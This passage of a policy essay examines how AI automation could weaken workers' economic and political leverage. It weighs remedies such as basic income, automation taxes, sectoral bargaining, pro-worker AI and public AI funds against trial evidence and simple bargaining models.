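*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the broadest argument. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. They suggest the second reason may matter more. As firms and governments replace people with AI to keep up with their rivals, that reason disappears. Deliberate control then weakens too, because people have less money to spend and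 officials rely on AI systems that few people understand.

Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that make replacement easier, so workers' loss of economic influence can spread to politics. This can happen without anyone planning it or AI systems seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to become irreversible, partly because an automated security force could prevent the protests that might otherwise stop it.

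The link between lost economic value and lost votes is plausible but rests mostly on the analogy with oil. The premise about competition is better supported for companies than for states. A company that refuses a much cheaper technology may go bankrupt, but a rich country can accept some inefficiency for decades, although military competition would leave its government less choice.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, which conflicts with the disruption those accounts describe. If millions of people lost their incomes, falling sales, riots or new laws could slow the building of AI systems before people had lost their influence. The process would then at least partly correct itself. This objection is weakest if change is slow enough that no single step provokes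 resistance, or if AI demand replaces the spending of the people who lost their jobs.

### What votes can do without work

The simplest objection to all these arguments is that an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If AI made most people unemployable, they would still be the majority and could vote for a share of AI profits.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but decide less. Politicians could depend on AI systems to advise them, write laws and interpret them. Politicians would also have less to lose by ignoring voters who paid little tax and whose cooperation they no longer needed. The disagreement is about why governments obey election results. Voters can keep their power without working if governments obey out of habit, law and fear of the courts. But if governments obey because an angry population could make the country ungovernable, voters'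 power depends on what people could refuse to do.

French history shows that people can lose the vote while the state still needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. After the revolution of 1848, France gave all men the vote. New restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties, which French voters had had little time to do.

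Pensioners are the best example of people with political power but no job. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the government than they pay in tax. Yet they vote in large numbers, and politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. If political voice came from work, older people should have lost theirs when they retired.

Pensioners have allies whom a jobless population would lack. Workers expect to retire, and many have parents they would otherwise have to support, so the people who pay for pensions also have reasons to defend them. Pensioners can also claim to have earned their income. If most adults depended on taxes paid by a few AI companies, those companies would have no such reasons to defend the payments and would have more money to spend opposing them. But the recipients would be a much larger share of voters than pensioners are now. Which difference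 matters more depends on how easily money can buy political outcomes.

The US elections of November 2026 provide some evidence on this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI was a prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring stronger safety rules did well, although AI seemed to decide few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

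Voters can therefore resist the AI industry while most of them still have jobs. The elections cannot show whether voters could do so after losing those jobs, but laws and institutions they create now could still be in place then.

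## Ways to strengthen the worker's position

Governments could try to raise the worker's outside option, the AI price or the worker's bargaining share. They could also leave wages alone and give people a share of the income from AI. The table applies the first three to the worker in the earlier example, whose outside option is 20 and whose whole job an AI system can do for 50. One column uses the Nash formula with Mengano's US bargaining share of 17 per cent. The other assumes that the AI price only caps her pay, which would otherwise be 60.

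| Change | Pay under the Nash formula | Pay if the AI price is a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.10 | 50 |
| Outside option rises from 20 to 30 | 33.40 | 50 |
| AI price rises from 50 to 60 | 26.80 | 60 |
| Bargaining share rises by 10 points | 28.10 | 50 |

Under the Nash formula, a better outside option helps her most. If the AI price is a cap, only dearer AI raises her pay.

### Raising the outside option

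A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work, so it does less for bargaining than its size suggests. If the worker in the table gets a basic income of 10, she has 30 without the job and 35.10 with it. The job still leaves her 5.10 better off, and the formula gives the same wage as before. A basic income could help her hold out for a better offer, though, because she would be less desperate for money.

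The largest recent US trial of a guaranteed income found little sign that it helps workers get better jobs. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Their income, excluding the transfer, was about $1,500 a year lower. Their jobs were no better, and the results rule out even small improvements.

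In a German trial, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, and they went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. But the trial was small, and everyone in it was aged 21 to 40 and lived alone.

Neither trial can show what a national basic income would do to wages. The recipients were scattered among people who got nothing, so employers had no reason to raise pay generally. An experiment in India changed workers' options across whole districts at once. India guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid public work a year, but payments often arrived late or not at all. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh that made payment more reliable, starting in randomly chosen areas. Participating households' earnings rose by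 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private employers paid more and hired more.

This is the best evidence that a higher outside option can raise pay for people in work. It comes from villages where the public job was a real alternative to farm labour and employers had no cheap machine to use instead. If a public job paid 55 and AI could do the private job for 50, the employer would buy the AI and the worker would take the public job. The guarantee would then protect her income without raising private pay.

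Unemployment insurance seems mainly to protect people who lose their jobs. More generous benefits in Austria left the pay of people in work almost unchanged. Benefits can help unemployed people find slightly better jobs. *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Nekoei and Weber, 2017) found that nine extra weeks of benefits raised Austrians' pay in their next job by about 0.5 per cent. In most US states, people who quit without good cause cannot claim benefits, so the benefits add little to a worker's threat to leave.

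### Taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms automate more than is good even for themselves. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the fall in her spending is spread across all the firms she bought from.

Suppose ten identical firms pay 100 for each job, and AI can do the job for 60. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and a displaced worker recovers 40 per cent of her old pay from a new job or benefits. Each replaced job saves its employer 40 and costs the industry 30 in sales, of which the employer bears only 3. The extra cost of installing AI rises steadily from nothing for the first job a firm automates to 100 for the last. Each firm therefore automates until that cost reaches 37. If the firms could decide together, they would count the full loss of 30 and stop when it reached 10.

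| | Each firm decides alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 37% | 10% |
| Workers' income per original job | 77.80 | 94.00 |
| Change in profit per original job | −3.15 | +0.50 |

The firms cannot solve the problem by promising each other restraint, because automating 37 per cent of jobs is most profitable for each firm whatever its rivals do. More competitors make the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

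In this model, most of the popular remedies do not change how much a firm chooses to automate. A basic income adds the same amount of spending however much a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Profit-sharing returns some of the lost spending to the industry, but in this example firms would still automate 34.5 per cent of jobs even if workers received all the profits. Severance pay makes it more expensive to replace workers, but a deal between a firm and its own staff does not account for other firms' losses. Retraining reduces the problem, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending.

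A tax of 27 on each automated job would charge the firm for the sales its rivals lose, and firms would stop automating at 10 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would lower the tax needed later. If AI has already taken over all work, there is no automation left to discourage, and their main policy becomes a basic income funded from profits.

The model assumes that pay stays above the AI price. Ana's did not, and if every worker settled as she did, firms would have little reason to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but point out that workers would then earn barely more than the machines cost. They also accept that falling interest rates could restore the lost spending, because owners save more of their income than workers do and cheaper loans encourage others to borrow and spend. Their case for the tax therefore holds only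 if interest rates cannot fall far enough or displaced workers cannot borrow.

### What an automation tax would cost

Taxing AI also reduces output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on digital services at rates of up to 40 per cent. When the supply of AI responds to the levy, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5 to 25 per cent lower than if supply had not responded. The levy still raises money, but there would be about a fifth less output to share. ITIF (2026), a US think tank that favours rapid innovation, says that moving taxes from labour to capital could slow the adoption of AI and reduce research spending.

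A tax on data centres also encourages companies to build them abroad. A tax on AI use at home would avoid this, but an American insurer that paid it would still have to compete with a foreign one that did not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest agreements between countries, or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

Whether the tax helps workers depends on its design. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has discussed a tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). In the earlier estimate, having an AI model do Ana's work would cost $30.60 an hour, of which tokens made up only $3.60. A 50 per cent token tax would therefore raise the cap on her pay by $1.80 an hour.

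*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares taxing computing power to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution, and recommends taxing AI services only when consumers buy them, which would exempt business use from token taxes. (Korinek is an unpaid economic adviser to Anthropic.) Such a tax might raise money efficiently, but Ana's employer would not pay it, so the vendor's quote would be as low as before. A government therefore has to choose between a tax that raises revenue efficiently and one that protects wages.

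### Raising the bargaining share

Only 6 per cent of US private-sector workers belong to a union, and membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI, as Ramamurti notes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*. In *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, the Economic Policy Institute proposes that Congress pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, clarify that workers may bargain over AI, and consider sector-wide bargaining. The Act would ban compulsory meetings at which employers argue against unions and allow fines for breaking labour law, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*.

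Sectoral bargaining sets terms for every firm in an industry, so a company cannot undercut its rivals by paying less. It also offers a way out of the AI layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rule out voluntary restraint because each firm would break its promise. A binding agreement that made every firm pay the same severance for each job it automates would work much like the automation tax they propose. It would not affect a new company that uses AI from the start and has no staff to replace.

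Evidence on how sectoral bargaining affects workers' share is mostly indirect. Mengano's estimate of the bargaining share was higher in France, where sector agreements cover nearly all employees, than in the United States, but the two countries differ in many other ways. California provides a closer test. In April 2024 it set a $20 minimum wage for fast-food chains, and it created a council of workers, employers and officials that can raise it. Reich and Sosinskiy (2024), in *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California*, found higher pay and no job losses, but Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, estimated that employment fell by 2.7 per cent.

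The risk is greater where AI can do the whole job. A sector agreement that raised Ana's pay above the vendor's $35 would also have to limit replacement by AI, or every insurer it covered would have a reason to switch.

A right to be consulted is weaker than a right to bargain. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, wants workers to have a legal right to shape AI that strongly affects them. Its article *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) points out that the Nordic countries have strong unions and some of the highest rates of AI adoption. Workers who expect a share of the gains may be more willing to help install the technology, though rich countries with skilled workforces would probably adopt AI quickly even without strong unions.

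A German reform made it possible to test whether giving workers seats on company boards raises their pay. Firms founded as stock corporations before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, and later ones did not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared the two groups and found no effect on wages or the labour share. Firms with worker directors invested slightly more, if anything. A minority of seats may still help workers learn early about plans for AI, which matters when they cannot see it being installed.

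### Steering the technology

Governments could also try to change what AI does. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, for example by helping people take on new tasks. They think companies invest too little in such tools, partly because developers and employers profit more from replacing people and partly because the industry believes in automation for its own sake. According to their paper's abstract, their nine proposals include changes to the tax code, stronger antitrust enforcement, legal ownership of workers' expertise, and public spending on AI for health care and education.

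A pro-worker tool raises a worker's output without improving the employer's alternative to her. If it adds 10 to her output, the Nash formula raises her pay by 1.70 at a 17 per cent share. She gains nothing if AI can already do the whole job, because her pay then does not depend on her output. Steering technology towards such tools therefore works best early. Korinek and Lockwood cite a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which steering becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

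Young people's employment has held up better in occupations that mostly use AI as an assistant. This is consistent with the idea of pro-worker AI, but it does not show that a government could get other occupations to use AI that way. Governments have the most influence where they buy the service themselves, as in much of education and health care.

### Owning the reserve

If AI labour earns the income that workers used to earn, people could own part of it. Alaska already does this on a small scale. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states. The dividend did not change the share of people with jobs,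 though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that local spending of the dividend created about as much work as some people gave up.

The dividend is far too small to replace a wage. A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $8.5 trillion to give each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a year, and more than $100 trillion to give them $12,000. No government could buy that much soon, but a fund that held shares in AI companies might grow as those companies grew.

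Korinek and Lockwood think the main attraction of public investment funds is that their returns would be modest if AI stalled and large if AI took over much of the economy. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, so if AI displaced workers, revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood also mention two private alternatives. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share very large profits. Under universal basic capital, people own shares in AI companies directly.

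If citizens owned AI shares directly, the government would still have to tax them for revenue. This is a political advantage over a state-owned AI fund, which would give the government income that did not depend on its people's work, as oil revenue does. But citizens could sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply, so ownership soon became concentrated.

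Taxes on AI profits may at first raise too little to compensate the workers who lose out. Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that when one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it undercuts. To compensate them, the government must also tax the workers whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Profits eventually grow large enough to cover the compensation. If the aim is only to keep replaceable workers as well off as before AI, the tax on the engineers rises and later falls, but if the aim is to give every worker an equal share of the gains, the tax rate keeps rising.

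For the longer term, Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely first on taxes on consumption, and on land and other things whose supply cannot grow. They also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest nearly everything, leaving neither wages nor consumption to tax. In their technical paper, they compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much leaves less to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax takes 4 per cent of the capital each year if people value next year's consumption 4 per cent less than this year's. With a 20 per cent return and people who prefer steadier consumption, the best tax rises to about 11 per cent.

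### Acting before leverage falls

The TUC argues that workers have unusual leverage now. Only about one in six UK firms is taking up AI, and those that do need employees' knowledge to make it work. Ford, for example, rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. AI is also becoming an election issue. But employers could need workers' knowledge less as AI systems learn the work, and workers could lose political influence if governments come to depend less on their taxes. Unions have an interest in saying that now is the time to act, but the argument does not depend on that interest. The proposals that need a legislature's support are easier to win while employers and politicians still need workers.

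In the United States the opportunity is narrower. Rand Wilson and Peter Olney urged the incoming Democratic Congress to pass the PRO Act (*There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, In These Times, December 2026). But Republicans have repeatedly blocked such bills (Rhinehart 2026, *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*), and President Trump could veto this one. States have moved faster in some areas. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress reported that Illinois had become the third state in two years to pass a sectoral bargaining law for rideshare drivers.

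Acting early also has drawbacks. A tax on automation would slow a technology whose effect on total employment is still hard to detect, and a government that bought AI shares at the top of a boom could lose money. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to build up consumption taxes and public funds gradually, and to avoid taxing AI equipment for now.

How easily a later government could undo each proposal matters as much as when it passes.

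| Proposal | What a later government could do |
|---|---|
| Basic income, unemployment insurance, public jobs | Cut the budget in any year |
| Automation tax | Repeal it, although firms that left may not return |
| Union rights | Repeal them or appoint hostile regulators, although existing unions and contracts would resist |
| Public fund | Stop the payments easily, but spend the capital only with difficulty if a constitution protects it |
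| Shares in people's own names | Take them only by seizing property, although owners may sell |

Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid from it. The dividend had strong public support, and in 1999 about 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Yet in 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the next year.

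A benefit that the legislature can cancel resembles the handouts in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which stop when the danger of revolt has passed. If workers' leverage is going to fall, the proposals that are hardest to reverse protect them best. Those proposals would also be the most damaging mistakes if AI turns out to still need human workers. Employers' choices are hard to undo too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that firms cannot easily recover what they spend on AI. A company that stops training beginners will have few experienced people to hire ten years later.
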